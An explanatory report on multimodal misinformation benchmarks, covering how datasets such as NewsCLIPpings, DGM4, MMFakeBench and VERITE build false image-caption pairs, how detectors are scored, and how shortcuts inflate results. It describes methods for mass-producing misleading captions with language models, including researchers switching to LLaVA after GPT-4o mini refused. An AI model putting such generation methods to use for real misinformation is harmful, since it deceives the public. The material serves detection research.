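# Gaps in multimodal misinformation benchmarks: synthetic data, narrow domains and missing real-world annotation

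## What a benchmark for image and video misinformation contains

Multimodal misinformation is a false or misleading message that depends on both words and an image, video or audio. A common form is a genuine photograph with a caption that names the wrong city. Computer scientists build detectors, which are programs that flag such messages, and compare them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples and a scoring rule. Researchers run a detector on every example, check its answers against the labels and publish the result, usually as a percentage.

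*An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets* (Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 such datasets, all published since 2019. It defines a claim as the thing to verify, in words, pictures or both. Evidence is outside information that bears on the claim, such as a news article or an earlier copy of the photo. A sample is one input to the detector, which in some datasets is a claim with evidence and in others the claim alone.

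### One post from X

In May 2024, during the pro-Palestinian protests at North American universities, X users shared a photo of steps spray-painted with the words "Free Palastine". One post began "Columbia Univ 'smart' kids spell 'Palestine' incorrectly". *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) gives this post as an example from X-POSE, its dataset of posts from X.

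The steps are in Canada. A user pointed this out in a Community Note, which X users can write on a post and other users can rate as helpful or not. The note identified the building as Tabaret Hall at the University of Ottawa, and all six recorded raters found it helpful.

According to *Week One Recap* in The Fulcrum, Ottawa's student newspaper, a masked person painted the steps in the photo on the evening of 1 May, and university employees washed the paint off the next morning. The rapper Macklemore then used footage of the steps in the video for "Hind's Hall", a song about a building that protesters had occupied at Columbia, and this is probably how the mix-up began. At the fact-checking site PolitiFact, O'Rourke (2024), in *Misspelled ‘free Palastine’ spray-painted at Canadian school, not Columbia University*, matched the photo to a point about ten seconds into the video. Just before that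 point, the number 550 is visible on the building, and Tabaret Hall's address is 550 Cumberland Street.

A dataset builder could record all of this in an entry like the one below, with the date of a near-identical post that both fact-checkers quote.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post | The photo, and text mocking Columbia students for the misspelling |
| Platform and date | X, 7 May 2024 |
| Verdict | False |
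| Kind of deception | Out-of-context image (wrong place) |
| True origin of the image | Tabaret Hall, University of Ottawa, 1–2 May 2024 |
| Evidence from before the post | The student newspaper's X post of 1 May; Macklemore's video of 6 May |
| Evidence from after the post | Fact-checks by O'Rourke (7 May) and Check Your Fact (10 May) |

Someone checking the post on the morning it appeared could have found the student newspaper's report, but not Check Your Fact's *Does Photo Show Misspelled Pro-Palestine Slogan At Columbia University?* (2024), which came out three days later. Giving that article to a detector would be temporal leakage, the use of evidence that did not exist when the post appeared. It would also be an information leak, because the article states the verdict. In X-POSE, 49.9% of the articles that Papadopoulos and colleagues collected as evidence are more recent than the posts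 they bear on, so the researchers also ran tests with earlier articles only.

Evidence can also be early enough but still wrong. For the Columbia post, the search found a passage from Pacific Pundit, which Papadopoulos and colleagues describe as unreliable and highly biased. The passage repeated the sneer about Columbia, and the detector returned "factually correct".

A dataset with a single true-or-false field cannot record which of a post's claims are true, false or unresolved. The post makes at least three claims: that the word is misspelled, that the place is Columbia and that students did it. The misspelling is real, but the place is wrong. The Fulcrum's *Protest continues, with more agitators and more community support* describes the painter as unaffiliated with the organisers of the Ottawa encampment, which leaves open whether a student of any university was responsible.

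### Kinds of deception

The Columbia post uses an out-of-context image, which is an authentic image presented as showing a different event, place, person or time. Variations on the post illustrate the other main kinds of misinformation. If someone had used Photoshop to add the slogan to a genuine photo of Columbia, the result would be an edited image. If they had used an image generator to make the whole scene, the result would be AI-generated media, meaning an image, video or sound that a generative model made or altered. If the slogan really had appeared at Columbia and the post falsely claimed that the university had paid for it, the image would be genuine and in its correct context, and only the text would be false.

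That last kind is fairly common. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post announcing that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all devices. The attached image correctly reported that the app was blocked in Italy and some other countries. The image had not been altered, but the text claimed far more than the image supported.

Researchers do not agree on how to classify this misinformation. Borenstein and colleagues list 25 mechanisms, based on a study of posts with Community Notes and a comparison of earlier classifications. The Columbia photo falls under "mismatch", which covers images presented with the wrong place, time, person or event. The DeepSeek post falls under "slanted", which covers images that the poster identifies correctly but interprets misleadingly. A "decorative" category covers images that play no part in the deception,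 such as a stock photo beside a false statistic. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses only three labels: deepfake, out-of-context image and misleading text. Its "deepfake" label includes any digitally manipulated picture, so a detector's score on that label combines results for conventional Photoshop edits and the output of image generators. Other papers call out-of-context images "repurposed".

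Individual posts can also fit more than one category. A Community Note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), on another post with the Ottawa photo, links to a "non-cropped image". Borenstein and colleagues count cropping as removing real details from a picture, so a strict annotator could label that version both edited and out of context. When two of the researchers independently classified about a hundred posts, they chose the same broad mechanism 65.2% of the time.

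### What the detector has to do

Benchmarks also differ in what a detector must decide. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann et al., 2026) lists 23 earlier multimodal benchmarks by their main task. Seventeen test claim verification, in which the detector must decide whether a claim is true, usually with the option of answering that there is not enough information. Five test out-of-context detection, in which it must decide whether an image belongs with the text. One tests manipulation detection, in which it must decide whether someone has altered the content.

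The right answer for the Columbia post depends on the task. It is "false" for claim verification, "mismatched" for out-of-context detection and, if the cropping doesn't count as an alteration, "unaltered" for manipulation detection. A perfect manipulation detector would therefore not flag the post, and the benchmark would score that as correct.

Another task, stance detection, involves determining only whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. The Pacific Pundit passage supports the claim about Columbia, so "supports" would be the correct label, but it would be a mistake to treat that label as a verdict on the post.

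Rothermel and colleagues combine several of these questions in one annotation procedure. Annotators first rate whether each image or video is authentic, then whether the claim presents it in its proper context, then whether the text is true, and finally whether the claim leaves out something crucial. The Columbia photo would pass on authenticity and fail on context, and the rating would stop there. The record would then show where the claim went wrong, which a "false" label alone would not.

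### Two meanings of "synthetic"

Researchers in this field use the word "synthetic" in two senses, sometimes in the same paper, which causes a good deal of confusion. Papadopoulos and colleagues use it for examples manufactured by researchers when they criticise reliance on "synthetic training data", and for pictures from generative models when they exclude "synthetic media" from the scope of X-POSE. Rothermel and colleagues use the first sense when they gloss synthetic claims as "invented".

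An example can be synthetic in one sense but not the other. Researchers built NewsCLIPpings, a widely used dataset from 2021, by using software to pair authentic news photos with captions from other stories. The photos are real, but the researchers created the false pairs, which never fooled anyone online. By contrast, if thousands of people share an AI-generated picture of a flood as news, the misinformation is real even though the picture is synthetic.

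In this report, a synthetic sample is a false example that researchers made for a dataset, by re-pairing, editing or generation, and that never circulated as misinformation. A real-world sample is one that people posted or shared. The flood picture is therefore a real-world sample, not a synthetic one, even though it contains AI-generated media.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of samples that the detector labels correctly. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 120 real and 120 fake posts from X, with no outside evidence. It scored 70.8%. Their separate figures for real and fake posts translate into these counts:

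| | GPT-4o answered "fake" | GPT-4o answered "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 120 fake posts | 109 | 11 |
| 120 real posts | 59 | 61 |

The model classified 170 of the 240 posts correctly, 109 of them fake and 61 real. That is 90.8% of the fake posts but only 50.8% of the real ones. Much of its success with fakes came from answering "fake" for 168 of the posts.

Macro-F1 is a score that takes both classes into account separately. For each class one computes two quantities. Precision is the share of the detector's "fake" answers that are correct, here 109/168, or 64.9%. Recall is the share of the fake posts that it caught, here 109/120, or 90.8%. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

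F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 score of 75.7% for the fake class and 63.5% for the real class. Macro-F1 is their unweighted average, 69.6%.

In this case macro-F1 is close to accuracy, because the test has equal numbers of real and fake posts. On a lopsided test the two scores can differ widely. If a test has 90 fake posts and 10 real ones, a program that always answers "fake" has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 94.7% for the fake class and zero for the real class, so its macro-F1 is 47.4%. That is the fairer score, because the program doesn't distinguish real posts from fake ones. Some published datasets are lopsided too; for example, Papadopoulos and colleagues count only 17 "supported" claims among the roughly 1,300 fact-checked claims in AVerImaTeC.

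Random guessing gets 50% accuracy on average on a balanced test with two possible answers. A program that ignores the posts and answers "fake" with probability *p* is right, on average, on a fraction *p* of the fake half and 1 − *p* of the real half, so its expected accuracy is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½ for any *p*. Guessing each answer with equal probability also gives a macro-F1 of about 50%, but giving the same answer every time gives only 33%.

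Scores slightly above 50% may also be due to chance. The main X-POSE test set has 557 posts, so the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about two percentage points. Papadopoulos and colleagues reasonably call a macro-F1 of 53.36% on that test "near-random".

Both scores weight every mistake equally. Rothermel and colleagues instead use mean squared error, which penalises a reversed verdict more heavily than an uncertain one.

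### Three complaints, and who should care

Critics of these benchmarks make three main complaints. Many datasets consist largely of synthetic samples, so a detector can do well on them even if it cannot recognise the falsehoods that people actually spread. Many also cover a narrow domain, such as English-language news, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector can judge a health rumour in Portuguese. Annotation is often incomplete too. According to *RW-Post* (2025), datasets tend to lack the original posts, reliable links to evidence or consistent explanations of the verdict.

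Platforms and newsrooms choosing a detector have to rely on published scores, at least at first, and a score that overstates a detector's performance can lead them to choose the wrong one. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues warn that detectors trained with fact-checkers' articles as evidence come to depend on them. Such articles usually don't exist in the first hours of a rumour, when a detector would be most useful.

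Even a sound benchmark score can mislead when false posts are rarer on a platform than in the test. If a platform ran GPT-4o, without outside evidence, on 10,000 posts of which 100 were false, and the error rates from the balanced test carried over, the model would catch about 91 of the false posts. It would also flag about 4,870 of the 9,900 true ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. The 70.8% overall accuracy isn't enough to work this out; that takes separate figures for real and fake posts and an estimate of how common false posts are on the platform.

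## How researchers manufacture false image-text pairs

News and photo-sharing sites publish millions of captioned photos, and most of the captions are true. Researchers can turn these true pairs into false ones by swapping the photo or caption for another, or by editing one of them. More recently, they have also used language models and image generators to create falsehoods from scratch.

### Shuffled captions and swapped names

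The simplest method is to shuffle the captions. In *Multimedia Semantic Integrity Assessment Using Joint Embedding Of Images And Text*, Jaiswal, Sabir and colleagues (2017) downloaded 239,968 captioned photos from Flickr and split them at random into training, validation and test sets. They then gave half of the validation and test photos a caption from another photo to create the MAIM dataset. Their motivating example pairs a photo of the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas with a caption that places it in France, but shuffling will rarely produce a mismatch that subtle. Sabir, AbdAlmageed and colleagues (2018), three of whom had helped to build MAIM, objected in *Deep Multimodal Image-Repurposing Detection* that an elephant photo might end up with a caption about a dining table.

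Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021), in *COSMOS*, used random captions only for training. They collected about 200,000 images and 450,000 captions from news sites and replaced names with general words, so that "Granby" became "location". For each image, their program scores the image's own caption and a random one from elsewhere. The training penalty is

max(0, S_random − S_own + margin)

which falls to zero once the true caption outscores the random one by a set margin. This teaches the program which objects go with which words, but nothing about the identity of people or places. The COSMOS test set is less artificial. It has 1,700 images with two captions each, from news outlets and the fact-checking site Snopes, and the researchers labelled it by hand.

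Random image-text pairs were already too easy to detect by 2021. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image fits a text. Given a news caption, its true photo and four random ones, CLIP picked the true photo 97.39% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

To build their dataset, MEIR, Sabir and colleagues grouped Flickr photos that had similar content and were taken within about 1.3 kilometres of each other. They then replaced the name of a person, place or organisation in a caption with a name of the same type from an unrelated group. When they changed a place, they also changed the GPS coordinates to keep the record consistent. Of the 57,940 records, 28,976 are manipulated, about half of them by a change of place. The altered captions vary in quality. One about a convent in Mexico became "Ex Convento at Dorena Bridge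 completed in 1555", though the Dorena Bridge is in Oregon.

Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency*, chose the replacements more carefully. Their TamperedNews dataset starts from 72,561 English-language news articles from 2014. In some versions, they replace a person with someone of the same gender, nationality or both. They replace a place with another of the same kind within a set distance, and a sports competition with another sports competition. Luo and colleagues list the dataset at 776,000 samples, presumably because they count the altered versions separately.

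Swapping names can still produce nonsense. *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of swapped captions that put the Indian parliament in Bangladesh and Skeldergate, a street in York, in San Francisco. A reader can reject the first caption without looking at the photo, which defeats the purpose of a multimodal test.

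### How NewsCLIPpings finds a plausible wrong photo

Luo and colleagues left photos and captions unaltered and looked for wrong photos that seemed to fit each caption. They worked from VisualNews, a collection of captioned photos from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post.

Their main tool was CLIP itself. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a text. OpenAI trained both parts on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image and its own text get embeddings that point in similar directions. The measure of this is cosine similarity:

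similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For each true pair, the software searches the collection for another photo to put with the caption. There are four kinds of search:

| Search | Photo it looks for | Restriction |
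|---|---|---|
| Caption to photo | The one with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption | The two captions share no names |
| Caption to caption | The one whose own caption is most similar to the caption | The two captions share no names |
| Person | One of the same person, whose own caption is as different as possible | The settings must not look too alike |
| Scene | The one whose setting looks most like that of the true photo | Neither caption names a person |

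The two news items must also be at least 30 days apart, which makes it less likely that the "wrong" photo actually shows the event.

In an early version, true photos tended to score higher with CLIP than the substitutes, so the scores partly revealed which photos were true. Luo and colleagues therefore preferred substitutes that scored at least as high as the true photo. Where none existed, they used the best available substitute, then deleted the weakest of these pairs until there were as many of them as pairs with the preferred substitutes. Picking the photo with the higher CLIP score for each caption is therefore right exactly half of the time.

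The full dataset has about 988,000 distinct pairs. Luo and colleagues also made a smaller set that draws equally on the four searches, which later papers tend to use. It has 85,360 pairs, of which 7,264 are for testing.

### A worked example

Suppose a news caption reads "Firefighters pump water from a flooded street in York". Its true photo, from December 2015, has a CLIP similarity of 0.31 to the caption. The caption-to-photo search might find the candidates below. The caption, photos and scores are invented.

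| Candidate photo | Similarity to the caption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Another street in York, the next day | 0.34 | Ruled out: same place, less than 30 days apart |
| A flooded street in Calgary, June 2013 | 0.33 | Selected |
| A fire crew at a warehouse in Boston, 2014 | 0.27 | Allowed, but a worse fit |
| A minister giving a budget speech, 2012 | 0.11 | Allowed, but a worse fit |

Shuffling would be as likely to pick the minister as the Calgary street. The search picks the Calgary street, which scores 0.33 against the true photo's 0.31, so the false pair goes into the group in which the wrong photo fits at least as well as the true one. Without the Calgary photo, the search would have picked Boston at 0.27. That pair would have fallen short of the true photo's score, and it could have been deleted if its shortfall was among the largest.

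Like the York pair, some real misinformation illustrates a real event with a photo of a similar scene elsewhere. *Synthetic Misinformers* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) describes a photo of a collapsed railway bridge that supposedly showed damage in Kursk, Russia, in May 2022. A bridge in Kursk was damaged that month, but the photo was from Murmansk in 2020.

The method could not produce their other example, a photo of litter at the Glastonbury festival in 2015 with a caption that presents it as the aftermath of Greta Thunberg's speech there in June 2022. Someone wrote that caption for this photo, most likely to embarrass Thunberg, when her speech was topical. NewsCLIPpings can only reuse captions that journalists wrote in good faith about something else. The York caption is still true as a sentence, accuses nobody, and refers to a flood that was old news when the researchers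 built the dataset.

The 30-day rule also excludes some realistic mistakes. The Ottawa photo in the post about Columbia was less than a week old, so the software would have rejected it as a substitute for a photo of Columbia from that week. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that producing *malicious* pairs would take additional effort.

People find the pairs hard to judge. Luo and colleagues showed 200 of them to crowd workers, five per pair, and told them not to use search engines. The workers correctly judged 96.2% of the true pairs but only 35.0% of the false ones. All five workers missed 31 of the 100 false pairs. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of these were answerable with more knowledge of the people and context, which leaves roughly ten that may have no detectable fault. A photo of a politician at one press conference can reasonably illustrate a caption about a different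 one. Labeling such a pair false is correct about where the photo came from, but is little evidence that anyone would be misled.

### Edited faces and words

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, altered the contents of news photos and captions. Their dataset, DGM4, also starts from VisualNews, but keeps only pairs about people. It contains four kinds of edit:

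- A face swap replaces the largest face in the photo with a random celebrity's.
- An expression edit changes the main face to the opposite emotion, for example from smiling to angry.
- A caption swap substitutes another caption that names the same person but has a different meaning.
- A sentiment edit replaces the emotional words in the caption with words of the opposite sentiment.

In the dataset built by Shao and colleagues, each photo can be original, face-swapped or expression-edited, and each caption can be original, swapped or sentiment-edited. Eight of the nine possible combinations are false. The dataset has 77,426 original pairs and 152,574 manipulated ones, including 32,693 with edits to both photo and caption. Shao's team then blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the images in a random half of the pairs, because images online are often degraded in similar ways.

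The software records the outline of each altered face and marks each altered word, so the labels show exactly where the edits are. A human annotator would take a long time to locate them and in some cases might not be able to. A propagandist puts a particular politician's face into a particular scene, but DGM4's edits have no such purpose and use an arbitrary celebrity's face.

### Falsehoods from generative models

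*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these methods with newly generated material. Of its 11,000 pairs, 3,300 are true, 3,300 have false text, 1,100 have a false image and 3,300 have text and an image that don't match.

The false text comes from three places: rumours that fact-checkers had investigated, altered Wikipedia sentences from an older dataset, and rumours that Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write. For some of these texts, ChatGPT expanded the rumour into a detailed scene and one of three image generators drew it. For sensitive subjects such as politics, the researchers used CLIP to find a suitable news photo. Although some of the rumours had circulated, the image-text pairs had not, so they are still synthetic.

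For the false images, volunteers went through 7,693 pictures that Reddit users had Photoshopped for a photo-editing game and chose 550 that conflicted with the facts. An image generator made the rest. In one case, ChatGPT turned a caption about boats on the Thames into "The Queen's face appears in the Thames", and the generator illustrated it. Most of the mismatched pairs come from earlier datasets, including NewsCLIPpings and DGM4.

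Liu and colleagues also asked 80 people to sort samples into the four groups. The participants misclassified 62.1% of them, which the researchers present as evidence that the dataset is realistic. This is weak evidence, because participants had to name the source of the falsehood as well as notice it. Samples can also be hard to categorise without resembling what people see online, as with the Queen's face in the Thames, which isn't a typical rumour.

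To build the far larger *FACTIFY3M*, Chakraborty, Pahwa and colleagues (2023) merged existing datasets of fake claims, since they considered false claims harder to collect at scale than true ones. A language model then paraphrased each claim, and a second model checked that the paraphrase still followed from the original. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced five pictures for each claim, and CLIP selected the one closest to the text. A third language model generated 135,000 fake news stories supporting the false claims.

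The researchers count about 947,000 claims in the dataset, about 316,000 of them false, and about 3.6 million paraphrases. One false claim is that the basketball player Magic Johnson gave blood during the Covid-19 pandemic. One paraphrase changes "sports star" to "a famous athlete" and "donate blood" to "give blood". Such paraphrases test whether a detector can handle different wording, but they add no new falsehoods, so the dataset's size overstates its variety.

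To build the 2025 dataset MisCaption This!, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave the vision-language model LLaVA photos with their true captions from NewsCLIPpings and asked it to rewrite the captions. They chose the instructions by testing whether LLaVA could detect its own output. Plain requests for fake news produced captions that it caught more than 80% of the time, so the researchers chose four subtler instructions, whose captions it caught 57% to 75% of the time. One of the resulting captions turned an anti-austerity demonstration into a pro-austerity one. Another described people in a flood as "enjoying a leisurely swim". Such captions resemble deliberate spin more than name swaps do, although they still concern old news.

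### Which of these datasets are still in use

NewsCLIPpings is the main one of these datasets still in use. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) describes it as the largest benchmark for out-of-context news and evaluates a detector on its smaller, balanced set. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) used the same set both as source material and for testing. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MMFakeBench as one of two benchmarks for measuring whether the text or the image alone is enough to reveal the answer. Parts of DGM4 also remain in use because MMFakeBench includes them.

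The 2025 LLaVA paper mentions MAIM, MEIR, TamperedNews and COSMOS only as earlier work, but it trains detectors on a newer collection of 847,693 captions with swapped names. Researchers therefore still use the technique that the earlier datasets introduced.

### The case for synthetic samples

The most obvious reason to make falsehoods instead of collecting them is that it is faster. Aneja and colleagues spent 100 hours collecting and labelling their 1,700 test images, or about three and a half minutes each. LLaVA generated 35,536 captions in 18.3 hours on a single graphics card, or about one every two seconds. Detectors also need many examples to learn from, and early hand-collected datasets were narrow. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, one from Twitter covered 17 events and one from Weibo covered 73.

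Researchers who make their own samples can also balance them. In NewsCLIPpings, every caption appears once with its true photo and once with a false one, so a program that uses only the captions cannot exceed 50% accuracy. Collected data is rarely balanced this way. In the COSMOS test set, for instance, the false captions come from Snopes and the true ones from news outlets, so the two may differ in style as well as in truth.

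Researchers also have good reason to manufacture examples of rare manipulations. DGM4 has 18,588 captions with reversed sentiment and 56,411 faces with altered expressions, and collecting enough real examples of either might take years. A set of known face swaps is also a sensible way for a newsroom to test whether a detector can find a swapped face at all.

Datasets that start from published news also have a privacy advantage. Luo and colleagues release only lists of which VisualNews photos and captions go together, so they don't have to redistribute anyone's social media posts. This advantage doesn't apply to MAIM and MEIR, which use Flickr users' photos. News archives also lose material over time. Müller-Budack and colleagues started from a collection of about 100,000 articles and could still find both the text and photo for only 72,561.

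The remaining argument for synthetic data is that researchers know the correct label because they made the sample. This is true of the edits in DGM4, but less so of generated text, because LLaVA sometimes produced rambling captions instead of false ones. When prompted to falsify a caption about a shopping centre in Kigali, it generated text about the city's thriving economy and the parked cars, none of which was clearly false. To reduce this problem, Papadopoulos and colleagues discarded captions that were much longer than the originals. The best-performing setting kept only 27.8% of the pairs.

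These are good arguments for training on synthetic samples and for testing one skill at a time, but they don't establish that a detector with a high score will also detect real misinformation. Papadopoulos and colleagues note in their 2023 comparison that a test set made by the same process as the training set only measures how well a detector handles pairs made that way. Luo and colleagues suggest using their pairs to supplement human-made fake news that is too scarce or lacks reliable labels.

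### Putting real and generated versions side by side

Including real claims and generated counterparts in the same dataset is one way to find out how much generation matters. *HINTSOFTRUTH* (van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related task, deciding whether a claim is worth a fact-checker's time, so its labels don't record whether the claim is true.

The main set has 12,277 pairs. The claims worth checking come from fact-checkers' articles, including many from India, Kenya and South Sudan. The other texts are mostly ordinary captions, such as descriptions of people in the street. The researchers then used two image generators to create new images for existing texts, and two vision-language models to write new captions for existing images. They kept the original label when they replaced the image, but labelled every new caption as not worth checking, reasoning that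 the models mostly wrote bland descriptions.

On the real pairs, the best model, Pixtral, was right 89.9% of the time, while TinyBERT, a very small model that reads only the text, was right 77.5% of the time. The generated versions affected the models differently. TinyBERT flagged more than half of the captions that one of the models had written for the fact-checkers' images. A small image-only model flagged ordinary Flickr scenes 66% more often when one generator had redrawn them and 54% more often when the other had. The results for BLIP2, which uses both text and image, changed less. Pixtral's were also mostly stable, but it flagged fact-checkers' claims 11% less often when the picture came from Flux, one of the generators.

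The picture results are more informative because only the origin of the picture changes, while the claim and the label stay the same. If a detector's answer changes, it is responding to something other than the claim. The caption results depend on the researchers' assumption that no generated caption was worth checking. The dataset also contains no model-generated falsehoods meant to deceive, so researchers can't use it to test whether invented lies are a good substitute for real ones.

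### The objection to making new misinformation

A dataset of convincing falsehoods can do harm if it leaks, and a published method can help people make their own. Luo and colleagues conceded in 2021 that others could use their technique to mass-produce misleading pairs. But they argued that it couldn't immediately support targeted attacks, because an attacker would still have to write captions to suit the story, by hand or with a language model whose style the matching software had not encountered. That argument is much weaker now that the LLaVA experiment has produced tailored captions in bulk with a free model and one consumer graphics card.

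One Factify 3M article includes an invented quotation in which Magic Johnson thanks the hospital staff and urges others to give blood. Johnson has HIV and is not allowed to donate. The original rumour was already false, and the dataset contains a more detailed version of it.

Researchers have responded mainly by restricting access. Liu and colleagues withhold the code that generated their samples and share the data only with verified researchers who accept a usage agreement. Papadopoulos and colleagues left their four LLaVA instructions out of the 2025 paper and offer them on request for research only. These precautions are reasonable but make it harder for outsiders to check how the samples were generated.

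Other precautions made the samples less like the misinformation that a detector would have to catch. Liu and colleagues avoided generating images for political rumours, so their benchmark is probably a weaker test of detecting fake pictures of politicians, one of the more worrying uses of image generators. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini often refused to write false captions for Papadopoulos and colleagues, who used LLaVA instead. Van der Meer and colleagues avoided prompts designed to produce harmful content, and their captions were too bland to be worth checking.

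## Experiments showing that models can pass without checking the claim

A detector can classify claims correctly without checking them. For example, if the false captions in a dataset are usually longer than the true ones, a program that measures only caption length will do well without using the photos. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. One way to look for shortcuts is to hide part of each sample, such as the photo, and see whether the score falls. Another is to replace a sophisticated detector with a crude one and see whether it does just as well.

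One Greek research group ran most of the experiments below. It has an interest in the results because it also built VERITE and X-POSE, two benchmarks that do relatively well in these experiments. However, the experiments are simple enough for other researchers to repeat.

### Detectors that see only the words or only the picture

A dataset has unimodal bias if the text alone or the image alone is enough to predict the label. In their paper *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias by training similar small neural networks on the text, on the images and on both. The networks received CLIP embeddings instead of raw words and pixels. If a task requires both text and image, the network trained on both should perform best.

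It lost on two widely used test sets, a Twitter dataset from a 2016 competition and the COSMOS test set.

| What the network received | Accuracy on Twitter | Accuracy on COSMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| Image only | 83.7% | 64.4% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% |

The Twitter figures come from models whose settings were chosen on the test set, a practice in several earlier papers that inflates scores. With a proper validation set, the image-only network still scored higher, at 81.0% to 77.3%.

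The Twitter dataset was designed for verifying images, and many of its fakes are edited pictures, for which the tweet's text hardly matters. It also has only 104 test images for 1,090 test tweets, so the same images recur with different text. When one picture was given to a detector with three different captions, the detector labeled it "true" every time.

In COSMOS, a detector can learn more from the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues classified a sample of 200 pairs and found that 41% combined a false claim, such as one about dead people voting, with a loosely related picture. The picture contributes little to the deception in these pairs, so a detector gains little from analyzing it.

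The text-only network's score also depended on its training data. After training on a version of NewsCLIPpings, whose captions are all genuine, it scored exactly 50% on COSMOS, no better than guessing. It did better than guessing after training on altered captions or on false captions written by people, which suggests that it had learned something about how false captions sound.

### How VERITE reuses each image and caption

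To build a fairer test, Papadopoulos and colleagues started from 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters of photos with misleading captions. They took the photo, the false caption and the true caption from each. They then used Google to find a different photo that seemed to fit the true caption. The Murmansk railway bridge, which a rumour had moved to the war in Ukraine, produced these three samples:

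| Photo | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge in Murmansk | Collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | True |
| The bridge in Murmansk | Damaged in 2022 during the Russia-Ukraine war | Miscaptioned |
| A collapsed bridge in Chile | Collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | Out of context |

The researchers call this modality balancing. The Murmansk photo appears with both a true and a false caption, so a model cannot tell from the photo alone which sample is true. The true caption also appears with both the right photo and a wrong one. The researchers also deleted giveaway words such as "allegedly" and rewrote the captions in a common format. The finished benchmark has 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned ones and 324 out-of-context ones.

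Balancing limits a detector that uses only the caption or only the photo, but such a detector can still beat guessing, which gets about 33%. A program that judged captions perfectly and ignored the photos could find all 338 miscaptioned pairs. If it labeled everything else true, it would get another 338 right, for a total of 67.6%. The equivalent maximum for a program that uses only the photos is 66.2%. In practice, the text-only networks reached at most 43.7% and the image-only ones 37.5%, while the best network using both reached 52.1%.

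The protection weakens when researchers test only two of the three classes at a time. In a test of true against miscaptioned pairs, every photo still appears under both labels, but each caption appears under only one. A text-only network scored 64.8% on that test, while two networks that also had the photos scored 64.5% and 58.4%. Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against using VERITE in this way, although they use it this way themselves in later papers.

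VERITE also consists only partly of real misinformation. Its miscaptioned claims circulated in slightly different words, but its out-of-context pairs are synthetic because the researchers found the mismatched photos themselves.

### The second caption in COSMOS

Aneja and colleagues built a detector that compares the two captions of each COSMOS image with each other and with the objects in the image. They reported 88% accuracy.

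In one false item, the first caption reads "Trampoline Bridge across the Seine, Paris". The second explains that the pictures show a design for an architecture competition. In their 2023 comparison of training sets, Papadopoulos and colleagues examined hundreds of items and found that the second caption of a false item generally either gives the correct description or says why the first is wrong. This is an information leak, since people who see a false post don't usually see the correction with it.

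The researchers therefore removed the second captions. Their best detector using both image and text scored 58.1%, not far above guessing, and their best text-only detector scored 59.1%. These detectors differed from the ones Aneja's team used, so the missing caption may not explain the whole drop from 88%.

Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021) note that the COSMOS method detects whether two captions put an image in the same context, and doesn't judge a single image-caption pair. The original test could therefore help someone who has already found two accounts of a photo, but the 88% is not the accuracy of a detector that sees only the post.

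### Six numbers in place of a fact-check

Abdelnabi and colleagues wanted to give detectors the kind of evidence that a person would look for online. For each image-caption pair in the balanced set of NewsCLIPpings, they ran a reverse image search on the photo and collected titles and captions from web pages that contained it. They also searched with the caption and found up to ten other images. Later papers call the result NewsCLIPpings+.

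The detector compares the caption with the text found by the search, and the photo with the images found by the search. It scored 84.7%, and more complex later detectors reached about 90%.

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) then built a deliberately simple competitor, MUSE, in *Similarity over Factuality*. For each sample, MUSE keeps the photo, the caption, and the most similar image and piece of text from the search. These four items make six pairs, and MUSE computes the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings in each pair. A small standard classifier, such as a decision tree, then predicts the label from those six numbers alone.

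Four of the six differ clearly between true and false samples. One of the four compares the image and the text that the searches found. These are the medians for the other three in NewsCLIPpings+:

| Similarity between | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and caption | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Photo and the image found | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Caption and the text found | 0.63 | 0.32 |

MUSE scored 90.0%, higher than the original detector and than SNIFFER, which is built on a large language model and scored 88.4%. One version of MUSE kept most of its accuracy when trained on only 710 samples, and did better than one might expect with 36.

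This happens because the true pairs are captioned photos copied from four major news outlets, whose sites search engines index well. A search for a true pair often finds the article it came from, or a closely related one. High similarity therefore tends to mean that the search engine found the original.

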